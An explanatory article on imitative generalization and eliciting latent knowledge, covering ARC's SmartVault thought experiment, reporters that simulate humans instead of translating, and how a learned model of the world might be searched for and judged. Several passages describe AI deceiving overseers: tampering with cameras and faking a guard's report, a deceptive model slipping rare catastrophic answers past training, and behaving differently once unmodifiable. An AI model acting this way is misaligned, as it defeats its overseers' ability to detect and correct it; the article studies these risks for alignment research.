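# Imitative generalization: having human overseers reason with a learned model of the world

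## Why an overseer may need a better model of the world

Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes proposed imitative generalization as a way to train AI systems that have learned more about the world than their overseers. An overseer is the person, possibly with AI assistants, whose judgments developers use to train a model. The method is meant to give the overseer some of what the system has learned. Machine learning can find patterns in data that nobody has written down, and an overseer who doesn't know them may be unable to tell a good plan from one that only looks good. Developers would search for the description of the world that lets people predict best, have people reason with that description, and train a model to imitate them.

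*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem behind the proposal with a thought experiment. ARC studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast should rate well.

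Some of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a replica or feed the camera a false picture. The forecast would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would rate it highly. The search therefore doesn't favour plans that keep the diamond over plans that only make it appear to be there.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat every sensor and because the owner would be constantly competing with their own security system. Sending a guard to look has the same problem, because the guard is another sensor. In the worst case, the vault incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

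The predictor's internal state is a better source of information. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, some part of the predictor's internal computation must reflect the tampering. The owner would therefore like to add a reporter, a model trained to answer questions in plain language using that internal state. In the ARC report's simplest design, the reporter is a second output on the predictor's network and shares all the computation that works out what is going on.

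The SmartVault is a caricature, but experiments on existing language models give some support to its central assumption. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites some in which models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and others in which researchers recovered truth-related information from a model's internal activity without using labels. A model can evidently contain knowledge that it does not yet express reliably.

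Training the reporter is harder than building it, because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. The obvious plan is to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and the video clearly shows everything it does, including its clumsy tampering. The reporter is trained on these cases, in the hope that it will keep answering truthfully in the hard ones.

### Two reporters with the same score

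To test that hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Each variable also has a rule that gives the probability of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it.

A simple model of a vault needs only three variables: whether the diamond is in the room, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and whether the picture shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two to the third. Suppose the diamond is in the room with probability 0.9, the camera has been tampered with, independently, with probability 0.01, and the picture shows a diamond if either is true. The picture then shows a diamond with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901. Someone who sees a diamond in the picture should believe that it is in the room with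 probability 0.9 ÷ 0.901, or about 99.9%. If that person then learns that there was tampering, the picture is no longer evidence and the probability falls back to 90%. This drop comes entirely from a variable that the picture doesn't show.

The predictor's net may be much larger than a person's and use different variables. In the ARC report's example, a person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A reporter could then answer a question about the diamond in two quite different ways.

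The direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human concepts. It searches the points in space for the one that holds the diamond, then names the human category that point belongs to. The human simulator takes only the visible evidence from the predictor (the video so far, the actions, and the forecast video), runs it through a copy of the human net, and gives the answer an overseer would have reached. The two respond to the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows:

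| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case: a thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | "No", because the predictor's variables place the diamond elsewhere | "No", because an overseer would see that it has gone |
| Undetectable tampering: the diamond leaves and a false picture replaces the real one | A diamond on its pedestal | "No", for the same reason as in the easy case | "Yes", because an overseer would believe the picture |

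Only the easy case can have reliable labels in the training data. When people can label a video correctly, the conclusion they would draw matches the truth, so the translator and the simulator give the same answer. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its error on the data, but both reporters have the same error. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change that. Which reporter training produces must therefore depend on something other than the labels, such as which one is easier for the network to represent.

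Labelling mistakes make matters worse. Suppose a good replica fooled the labeller in five of 10,000 videos. The direct translator answers "no" in those five cases, and training penalises it for being right. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score. Christiano and colleagues are not very worried about these mistakes. They reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. They suggest that developers could get closer to that rate by penalising only answers that are clearly worse than some alternative, and by training AI critics to point out how a label might be wrong. They worry more that even perfect labels would not guarantee that training produces the direct translator.

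In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize both points. They study an AI that is rewarded whenever an evaluator believes its answer to a question. They call an AI that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be human. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that remains optimal for its training reward under all changes of circumstance is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

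The result for error-free labels is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. It shows that training cannot be guaranteed to avoid the bad outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. It also covers only training methods that do not favour one equally capable AI over another, so it does not apply to a method that uses the network's internals to favour translation over simulation. The proofs also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the developers' task easier.

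### The builder and the breaker

Under ARC's rules, a possible failure is enough to reject a training method. Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a world in which that method fails. The breaker first specifies how the predictor and the people reason. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then object that the story is incoherent or implausible. The breaker needs a new story if the objection holds, and otherwise the builder needs a new method.

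To win, the breaker needs a question that the model understands and an answer that is unambiguously wrong, and the model has to know better. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies when the vault has replaced the diamond with a fake, but "Is it still the same diamond?" does not qualify when someone has exchanged the stone's atoms one at a time over many years. In the discussion that followed ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra added that the method of theft may be beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

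*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* notes that, within those limits, any counterexample is allowed, however improbable. The Bayes nets are an example. Nobody expects a large neural network to consist of one tidy Bayes net, but it could reason that way about some things, and ARC would find it odd if a sound method failed just because it did. The standard is this strict for fear that methods tested on today's systems will fail soon after AI surpasses people, when there is too little time to devise new ones. Counterexamples on paper are also much quicker to produce than experiments.

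The drawback of this game is that a defeat is only weak evidence about how often a method would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues would combine several of the defeated methods if they were given a powerful AI tomorrow. At the time of the report, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that any worst-case solution exists.

A solution must also be competitive, meaning it may use only a little more computation than training the same system without the safety method. The resulting model must run about as fast as the unsafe one and do its original job about as well. Without this condition the problem would be less interesting, since developers could decline to build anything they do not understand. ARC is concerned about a world in which incomprehensible systems work very well and somebody will deploy them unless a safe version requires about the same resources.

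In one round of the game, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the videos. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong, so the new labels count against it. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches every label the operator can produce, but it still relies entirely on the human model of the world. When the AI later corrupts the vault's memory chips through a physical effect in transistors that no person understands, the reporter does not detect the tampering.

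### Helping people to understand more

The natural response is to help people understand more, using AI assistants whose work they can check. Two proposals for doing this come up often in this subject.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with a stronger model.

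*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Neither technique is settled. The 2018 amplification experiments used five artificial computing tasks and a hand-written program in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split up real questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that experts may disagree even about the pieces of a vague research question, in which case splitting it helps only to the extent that the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

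In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether stronger models had solved programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic made the judges more accurate in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The evidence is limited because there were only five pairings and both kinds of task have answers that a computer can verify, unlike most questions an overseer would want to ask.

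Christiano and colleagues set such doubts aside and suppose that the assistants work as well as anyone could hope, but they still find a counterexample. The assistants extend human understanding as science does, through hypotheses, experiments and arguments that people can follow. Gradient descent keeps any change that improves the forecast, whether or not anyone can understand it, and for some kinds of knowledge this may take much less computation. The ARC report gives the example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version might take far less computation to train than a model able to explain why a given protein folds as it does. A developer who must stay competitive would then run out of computation before the assistants had taught the overseers everything the predictor had learned, and the vault could exploit whatever people had not been taught.

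Imitative generalization is an attempt to close this gap. If gradient descent is the better way to find out how the world works, people can use it to improve the overseer's beliefs as well as to train the predictor. The method searches over the changes that people could make to their picture of the world for the one that lets them, with AI assistance, predict the data best. People then use that picture in place of their own when they operate the vault and label its videos. An overseer whose new picture included the odd behaviour of transistors could recognise the attack on the memory chips, even if no scientist had ever worked out how it was done.

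## How imitative generalization works

The method grew out of Christiano's (2020) essay *Inaccessible Information*, which is about knowledge that a model has and people cannot check. Christiano imagined a model that predicts very well what a woman called Alice will say next. Developers can compare its predictions with what Alice actually says. The model may also contain a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but developers cannot directly test its answers about that. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, defines information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also provide it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict what happens in a day might also correctly predict what happens in a month. All other information is inaccessible, including where the diamond is after tampering that no camera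 shows.

A month later, *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed a way to get at some of this information. Christiano traced part of the problem to the prior that neural networks use. A prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. Neural networks have no explicit prior, but their design and training make some patterns easier to fit than others, which has the same effect. When several patterns fit the data, the network may end up with the one that needs the smallest weights, or the one that gradient descent finds most easily. Christiano thinks neither criterion comes anywhere near the beliefs of a person who has learned from the same data.

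His companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*, gives two reasons to regard this as a safety problem, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) summarises. A human simulator may be simpler to learn, so training may settle on it. Training may also produce a model that pursues an unrelated goal and predicts well only while this serves that goal.

Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) gave the method its present name and explained a simplified version that leaves out amplification. Barnes describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that she and her colleagues had a direction that seemed right but no version that seemed likely to work.

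### From a forecaster to a model of a forecaster

Christiano starts from a case that needs no machine learning. Suppose D is a set of past questions with known answers, and D′ is a set of new questions without answers. For example, D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D′ questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D′. If the future differs from the past, the network's prior determines how it extends the patterns it found in D.

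When D and D′ are both small, the developers can hire someone to read all of D, learn from it and forecast the answers in D′. The forecasts will be no better than a human can make, but they don't depend on a network.

Now suppose that D′ is too large for this, while D is still small enough to read. The developers can pay people who have studied D to answer a random sample of the questions in D′. They then train a network to predict those people's answers and use it for the remaining questions. People generalize from the past to the future, and the network only has to answer more questions from the same distribution it was trained on. Machine learning is most reliable under this condition, and the method is meant to use networks only then.

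The hard case is when D is also large. It might hold billions of examples, while the forecasters have time to read only a few pages. The developers could still ask for forecasts on D′, but the Alignment Newsletter points out that the forecasters would not have updated their beliefs on D. A network trained directly on D might then have learned much more than they have.

Christiano's solution is to give the forecaster a few pages of background material, Z, and ask them to take it as true. Z might contain explicit models for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions, and estimates of many quantities. The task is then to find the Z that best conveys what the forecaster would have learned from D.

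### The objective

Scoring a candidate Z takes two kinds of human judgment. People say how probable they find Z on its face. They also say how probable they would find a given answer to a given question if everything in Z were true. The method looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every question x and its known answer y in D. Prior(Z) is the probability that people give to Z. The term f(y | x, Z) is a model's estimate of the probability that people would give to the answer y if they assumed Z. Since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, the best score is the one closest to zero. With natural logarithms, a Z that leads people to give the right answer a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 on that question, and a Z that leads them to give it 0.01 loses 4.6.

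*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this expression from Bayes' rule. Given D, the probability of Z is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of D given Z. If the answers are independent once Z is fixed, the probability of D given Z is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Bayes' rule also divides by the overall probability of D, but this is the same for every Z, so it doesn't affect which Z is best.

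The independence assumption makes the task manageable for people. A person judging one question needs only that question and Z, so nobody has to think about two data points at once. The computer then combines billions of these judgments, which people cannot do. The assumption also means that Z must contain whatever the questions have in common. If ten questions in D concern the same election and Z doesn't mention it, the answer to one cannot help a forecaster with the other nine.

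Z can include uncertain beliefs. In Christiano's example, Z includes the belief that R0, the average number of people infected by one case of a disease, is equally likely to be any value between 2 and 3. Such a Z is a set of beliefs about the world, and it makes little sense to ask for the probability that it is true. The first term therefore becomes a penalty for how far the beliefs in Z depart from the beliefs people started with, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Barnes states that, with this change, the method gives exactly the same result as a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

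The match is exact only if the search finds the best Z, people's probabilities are coherent, and the scoring treats uncertainty correctly. Suppose that under Z a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and D contains one head and one tail. Someone who judges each toss separately gives both results a probability of one half, so Z seems to fit, even though the two tosses together are impossible under Z. A correct update would score each possibility within Z separately and then average the logarithms.

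It is also somewhat unclear what the search should return. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that Christiano wants a full set of updated beliefs, but the procedure, as concretely described, seems to yield only the most probable Z. Barnes told AXRP that the search was not meant to return a single best guess.

### What people do and what the models do

Barnes turns the objective into a procedure in which three models imitate three kinds of human judgment:

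1. People look at candidate versions of Z and judge how plausible each one is. A model learns to reproduce these judgments, which gives an estimate of Prior(Z).
2. People look at a question from D, a possible answer and a candidate Z. They judge how plausible the answer would be if Z were true. Another model learns to reproduce these judgments, and this model is f.
3. A search looks for the Z with the highest total score, using the two models in place of people.
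4. As the search reaches new kinds of Z, people judge those as well, and the developers retrain both models on the new judgments.
5. People take the best version found, Z\*, and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D′. A third model learns to predict their answers and then answers the rest of D′.

Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask anyone for the exact probability of a long document. She would have people judge which of two versions of Z is more plausible, and compare answers the same way. A model can learn a numerical score from many such comparisons.

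Without the retraining in step 4, the search would break the method's own rule. A model that has learned how people judge one kind of Z may be wrong about a very different kind, and a search for high scores could exploit the error. Christiano would therefore train f while the search runs, always on the current Z, with questions from both D and D′. f then needs to be accurate only for versions of Z close to the current one. Searching through long texts is a harder problem, and one idea is to train a model to imitate how people revise Z.

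The model from step 5 learns to answer as an overseer would when reasoning with Z\* instead of only their own beliefs, but it never receives Z\* itself. If developers doubt one of its answers, they can ask a person who has Z\* the same question and compare the answers.

In imitative generalization, people have to make the predictions themselves with the help of Z, so a Z that sounds sensible but doesn't help them predict gets a poor score. If one model were instead trained to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious, nothing would force its explanations to match the reasoning behind its predictions.

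The basic version is still not competitive. A forecaster with a few pages of notes would do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D, and perhaps much worse than a network trained on it. Christiano proposes using amplification or debate to supply the judgments in steps 1 and 2. Z could then be as large as a library, since no single person would have to read it all. Two models might debate what to predict about x if everything in Z were true, each quoting short passages from Z to support its case.

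Debate would also benefit from this arrangement. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about whether to approach a physics problem through conservation of energy or through forces. Each may have no argument except that one approach has worked better on the many problems they have tried. To settle the point within the debate, they would have to go back through all those problems, and do so again whenever a similar claim came up. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and records the lesson in Z, where either debater can cite it.

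### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photos of dogs. D contains photos labelled by breed, and every husky in it is standing on snow. D′ contains unlabelled photos, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on D may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule works as well as recognising the dog on D, but it fails for the huskies on grass in D′.

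The people available to label photos know what dogs are but don't know the breeds, and they have no guidebook. Z is a set of written instructions for them. One version might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another might tell them to look for white pixels in the lower half of the picture. Even people who have never heard of huskies will find the first version more plausible, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the ground beneath it.

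Some invented numbers show how the scoring works. Suppose D has 100 photos. People give the wolf-like dog rule a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the white pixel rule a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,000. The table gives the scores in natural logarithms, first when people give each correct label a probability of 0.9 under either rule, and then when the white pixel rule does better.

| Rule in Z | Probability given to each correct label | Log prior | Sum over 100 photos | Total |
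|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | 0.90 | −6.9 | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| White pixels below | 0.90 | −13.8 | −10.5 | −24.4 |
| White pixels below | 0.97 | −13.8 | −3.0 | −16.9 |

When the rules fit equally well, as in the situation Barnes describes, the human prior strongly favors the wolf-like dog rule. But the white pixel rule might well fit better, since snow is easy to see and a person with a one-line description could mistake another fluffy breed for a husky. At 0.97 per label, the white pixel rule wins despite its much lower prior.

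The human prior is worth a fixed amount, while an advantage in fit grows with every example. In these figures, people's thousandfold preference for the wolf-like dog is worth 6.9 points, and the white pixel rule gains about 0.075 points per photo, so it takes the lead at the 93rd photo. Even if people preferred the wolf-like dog by a factor of a million, the white pixel rule would take the lead at the 185th. With a realistic amount of data, the prior reliably settles the choice only between versions of Z that fit almost equally well.

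More varied data would help a lot. If one of the 100 photos showed a husky on grass, and the white pixel rule led people to give the correct label a probability of 0.03, the rule's total would fall to −20.3 and it would lose. But the developers may have no such photo, and the method is meant for cases where D differs from D′.

A better Z would also help. The instructions could describe the wolf-like dog and add that the huskies in this collection are all on snow. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a probability of 0.97 for each label, this version would score −12.3 and beat the other two. People using it could still recognise a husky on grass, because they would know that the snow was peculiar to the old photos. But this only works if the search finds such a version and people can use it.

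The problem is worst for a Z that consists only of an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. Barnes told AXRP that this Z would do very well on D but would still leave the developers with a network whose answers on D′ they had no reason to trust. She concluded that the human prior has to penalize it. This seems unlikely to be enough by itself, because in a set of a million photos, a millionfold preference for a Z that people understand makes up for a disadvantage of only about 14 millionths of a point per photo. Barnes hopes that whenever a network contains some further structure that people could understand, a Z that describes it will beat an instruction to trust the network. That would require the understandable Z to predict about as well as the network does.

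The same figures show why it matters whether the search returns one Z or a range of them. In the last row of the table, the white pixel rule leads the wolf-like dog rule by about 0.6 points, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. If these were the only two options, the white pixel rule should get a probability of 64% and the wolf-like dog rule 36%, but a search for the single best Z discards the wolf-like dog rule entirely. A reader of the Alignment Newsletter raised a general form of this objection, arguing that the single best Z will tend to be too complex and to overfit the data.

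People's priors may also be poor, especially on unfamiliar subjects. The best reason to use them is that no better source is available. If people with good AI assistance came to think that a neural network's prior was more reliable than their own, they could adopt it. Human priors are therefore a reasonable starting point, but they don't guarantee that Z\* will be true.

### How much of the generalization is human

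Christiano wrote that once people label a sample of D′, the generalization comes "entirely from human beliefs", not from the network's structure. Readers disputed this. One commenter, ESRogs, asked whether the same problem arises again in the model that predicts people's answers, since it is also a neural network with a strange prior.

Christiano replied that developers can draw as many samples from D′ as they like, and that neural networks work fine when they are trained and run on the same distribution.

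This answers most of the objection, but "entirely" is too strong. As a commenter called wangscarpet pointed out, two networks of different designs would almost certainly give slightly different answers after training on the same human labels, and those differences cannot come from the people. They should shrink as people label more of D′, whereas in the ordinary approach a network would not learn how to handle grass from more photos of huskies on snow. The method therefore replaces an error that the available data cannot correct with one that people can reduce by labelling more.

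Imitative generalization doesn't remove the other weaknesses of neural networks. When a reader asked whether an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause a mistake, Christiano said it would. The final model is an ordinary network trained on overseers' judgments, much like existing image classifiers.

The same-distribution argument also depends on how developers train the models that help people use a large Z through amplification or debate. A commenter, jon_crescent, worried that developers would train these models on D and then run them on D′, which the method is meant to avoid. Christiano answered that they should either use separate models for the two sets or train one model on both.

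Rare failures are a more serious difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. The model cannot tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer at random, with probability 1/(10N) each time. For large N, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a deceptive model could survive training in this way whenever the amount of data is finite.

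Christiano accepted that random sampling gives a bound only on the average quality of the answers, and that developers need some other technique for failures too rare to appear in training. One candidate is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. He argued that imitative generalization is valuable because it makes such techniques usable. Without it, overseers do not know enough to tell whether an answer is good, so even a perfect search for failures would not help them. Imitative generalization is supposed to reduce the problem to one of robustness, which adversarial training might then solve.

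That reply is reasonable if Z\* gives overseers the knowledge they need, but it leaves a large problem to other methods. Developers can also only approximate the condition that questions in training and use come from a single distribution, since, as Christiano noted, real-world questions will change between the two. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a model might keep track of time, or detect that its developers can no longer modify it, and could then behave differently however carefully they had drawn the sample. Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's post for the Alignment Newsletter, similarly argues that training gives a system an incentive to generalize as people do, but that the system might still seek power and give human-like answers only as a means to it.

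Charlie Steiner raised another objection, asking what would stop f from absorbing facts about the world that belong in Z. A model with background knowledge can predict better, and f would normally have many more parameters than Z. If f learned to recognise huskies by itself, the scores would be excellent whatever Z contained, and people would learn nothing from Z.

Christiano replied that nothing in training pushes f to do this, because developers never train it to predict the data. They train it only to predict what a person would say after reading Z, with or without the help of amplification or debate. Suppose Z doesn't mention huskies. A labeller who has never heard of the breed can only guess, so f is accurate if it predicts that the labeller would be unsure. Training would penalise a version of f that confidently gave the right label, because that isn't what the labeller would say. Only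 the search for Z uses the correct answers in D.

Christiano compares the person to a programming language and Z to a program written in it. In this comparison, f quickly estimates the program's output when running it would take too long. The comparison holds as long as f stays close to what people would say about the current Z, which is another reason to keep collecting their judgments during the search. If f does stay close, overseers learn from D only through Z, so they can learn only as much as Z can express.

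## What form the learned model could take

Barnes wants Z to capture everything a neural network could learn, be easy to optimise, and make sense to a person. The weights of an ordinary network hold a great deal, and gradient descent finds them efficiently, but a person reading them sees only numbers. A few pages of notes are easy to read but leave out most of D. Barnes told AXRP that the core hard problem was to find something people can understand that is also about as easy to optimise as a large network.

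### Written text

The simplest candidate is a long document. Barnes imagined one that lists physical constants, laws of physics and principles for understanding history, supported only by their fit to the data. Christiano thinks text is in some sense universal, provided amplification or debate works at all. But to express complex beliefs, the text might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than f, the model that learns to apply it.

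Text is also hard to optimize. When a network makes an error, calculus shows which way to adjust each weight, so training can improve millions of weights in one step. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so a search over text has to propose whole edits, such as replacing "fluffy" with another word, and score each one.

Barnes thinks a bigger problem is that some knowledge may be very hard to put into words. Someone could probably learn a dog breed much more easily from a few photos than from a description, because people recognise animals without knowing quite how. A labeller who works through a list of features may do worse than one who just looks. Diagrams of each breed's main characteristics could help, but they would rely mostly on the labeller's visual recognition.

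People have no comparable talent for protein folding, and Barnes finds it much less clear how to help a person understand instructions about it, with or without pictures. Text therefore looks weakest in subjects where a network is most likely to know more than its overseers.

### A network with notes

Another option is to keep the neural network and attach notes in plain language about what its parts do. One note might be "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears", and another "the last neuron shows whether the dog is a husky". To label a photo, a person runs the network on it, sees which parts respond and reads their notes. The same notes may help with other questions about the photo, such as whether the dog's tail is visible.

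Z now consists of the weights and the notes, and the search adjusts both. The prior measures how plausible people find the combination, and the fit depends on how well they label photos when they trust the notes. To give the search a good starting point, developers can first train the network on D in the ordinary way, so that it already contains detectors for features such as ears and coats.

Barnes explains the advantage of an annotated network over text with the example of a blind person who has to label the photos. Written instructions would have to take this person through each picture pixel by pixel, with calculations to find the edges and then the shapes. The instructions would be enormous and very hard to follow. With an annotated network, the person can read off that the detectors for floppy ears and a fluffy coat are active, without needing to know how those detectors work.

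Most people looking at protein data are in a similar position to the blind labeller. But the labeller already knows what ears are, whereas a network that predicts how proteins fold may contain detectors for things that have no name.

The notes may also be false, and checking them against the labels in D will not always expose the error. Suppose the last neuron responds to snow, its note says "husky", and every husky in D is standing on snow. People who trust the note will label those photos correctly, so the network fits D as well as one with a real husky detector. Barnes relies on the human prior to reject this network. People who inspect it would notice that a strong signal from the snow detector activates the "husky" neuron without any contribution from ears, tail or coat. They would judge this implausible, and the combination of network and notes would score lower.

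That check assumes the note on the snow detector is correct. If the note were "fluffy white coat", the connection to "husky" would look sensible. People would have to look further down the network and ask why a coat detector takes its input from the bottom of the picture, and they might have to continue until they reached parts simple enough to compare with the pixels. The more of the network they leave as a black box, the less the prior helps them catch a wrong note.

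Barnes also leaves open what kind of notes would let a person use everything a network knows, or understand that knowledge well enough to judge whether it is plausible. Researchers have since begun to measure how much of a network's activity such descriptions capture.

### A model that nobody reads whole

If Z were a text of a trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to finish it. Debate avoids this because the judge reads only the passages that the debaters cite. Barnes told AXRP that the debaters could argue about the prior in the same way, with one of them citing an unreasonable passage as a reason to rate Z less plausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to a person spending a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. They would leave most of Wikipedia unread but give much better answers than they could without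 it.

Nobody could write out such a text either, so Christiano proposed that a second model, M, produce any part of it on request. In the simplest version, M receives a number i and returns the ith word. Christiano doubted this would work for one long sequence of words, because it could make M's task too hard, and he preferred to arrange Z as a tree.

The top of the tree is a complex object, which M can describe in terms of slightly simpler objects. M can describe each of those in terms of simpler ones, and so on down to something a person can read directly. If every object refers to 1,000 simpler ones, there are a billion passages three levels down. A person with one question doesn't need to read them all, because debaters can follow a single branch, and M only ever has to unpack one step at a time. One object at the top can therefore represent an idea that would take a shelf of books to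 explain in full.

This makes Z easier to consult but harder to search for. The model f has to know which Z it is applying, and M is too large to hand to it as an input. Christiano's solution is a compact code, written as a small z. M receives the code along with each request, so that a different code makes it produce a different tree. The procedure is then roughly as follows:

1. People, with help from amplification, propose many versions of Z. M learns to imitate their proposals and to represent each one by a code.
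2. Amplification or debate trains f and the prior to judge a code. Whenever they need a passage from Z, they ask M to produce it from that code.
3. The search looks for the code with the best total score, using the same formula as before with z in place of Z.

Searching among codes should be easier than searching among texts, since a small change to a code can produce a slightly different Z. The plan depends on M being fairly easy to train, and on the search among codes being easier than the corresponding search among neural networks. Christiano found both quite plausible. But M learns from what people propose, even with a great deal of assistance, so the search may be unable to reach knowledge that gradient descent would have found but people would never have thought to propose, even if the tree is huge.

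About a year later, Christiano had largely moved away from this design. In a reply to a reader, Christiano reasoned that a network's weights are already a condensed version of D and that Z only has to compete with those weights. Z should therefore be roughly as large as the network and reflect its structure, making it more like the annotated network than a library. Christiano assumed for the time being that people have plenty of time to study a Z of that size. Even then, the task seemed really hard, and perhaps only a restatement of the original problem.

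None of these designs requires a person to hold all of Z in mind, so a model can be usable without anyone understanding all of it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* distinguishes two tasks that people must be able to perform, using Z to predict the answer to a question and estimating how probable Z is as a whole. A model is usable if people can do both, with AI assistance, while looking at only a small part of it at a time.

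Using Z to predict is easier than estimating the probability of Z. Someone with a photo of a husky needs the passages about similar-looking dogs and can ignore those about tomatoes. But to estimate the probability of Z, they have to consider every passage and how it bears on the others.

### Judging the whole from its parts

Geoffrey Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) examines this second task. It assumes that Z is a network that produces statements on request. The prior probability of Z is then the probability that all the statements it could produce are true.

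Taken literally, this makes almost any large Z extremely improbable. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a thousand independent statements, each 99% certain, have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of all being true. A single statement that is certainly false brings the probability to zero. Irving would therefore let Z include probabilities for its statements.

The statements are also not all independent. In Irving's example, Z contains two slightly different wordings of the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Suppose each version has a probability of 0.9. They are true or false together, so the probability that both are true is still about 0.9. If Z also includes the statement that tomatoes are usually red, again with probability 0.9, the probability that all three are true falls to about 0.8, because tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies.

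Misjudging these connections can make the prior badly wrong. If Z contains 100 rewordings of the statement about huskies and people treat them as independent, the log prior falls by 10.5 points when it should fall by about 0.1. That error could outweigh people's thousandfold preference for the wolf-like dog in the earlier photo example, which was worth only 6.9 points.

Irving doubts that the statements come in separate groups, which would let people judge each group once and multiply the results. Neural networks represent sentences as points in a continuous space, and a path through that space can lead from huskies to tomatoes through a long series of sentences, each closely related to its neighbours. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a network produced such paths. The sentences along them were almost always grammatical and often kept to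 a consistent topic for a stretch. One path also went directly from a sentence meaning "I can't do it" to one meaning "I can do it", and a Z that asserted both would have a probability of zero.

Irving hopes that people can still recover the probability of Z from judgments about a few statements at a time. His n-way assumption is that the probability of Z can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some manageable n. He has no precise way to justify this, but people seem to rely on something similar when they judge a complicated argument by a few of its claims.

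Rohin Shah thought ordinary debate might be enough. For example, one debater puts the probability of Z at 10⁻³⁰ and splits this into 10⁻¹³ for the first half of Z and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The opponent accepts the first number but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹. They then split the second half, and continue until the human judge has to settle only their disagreement about a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog".

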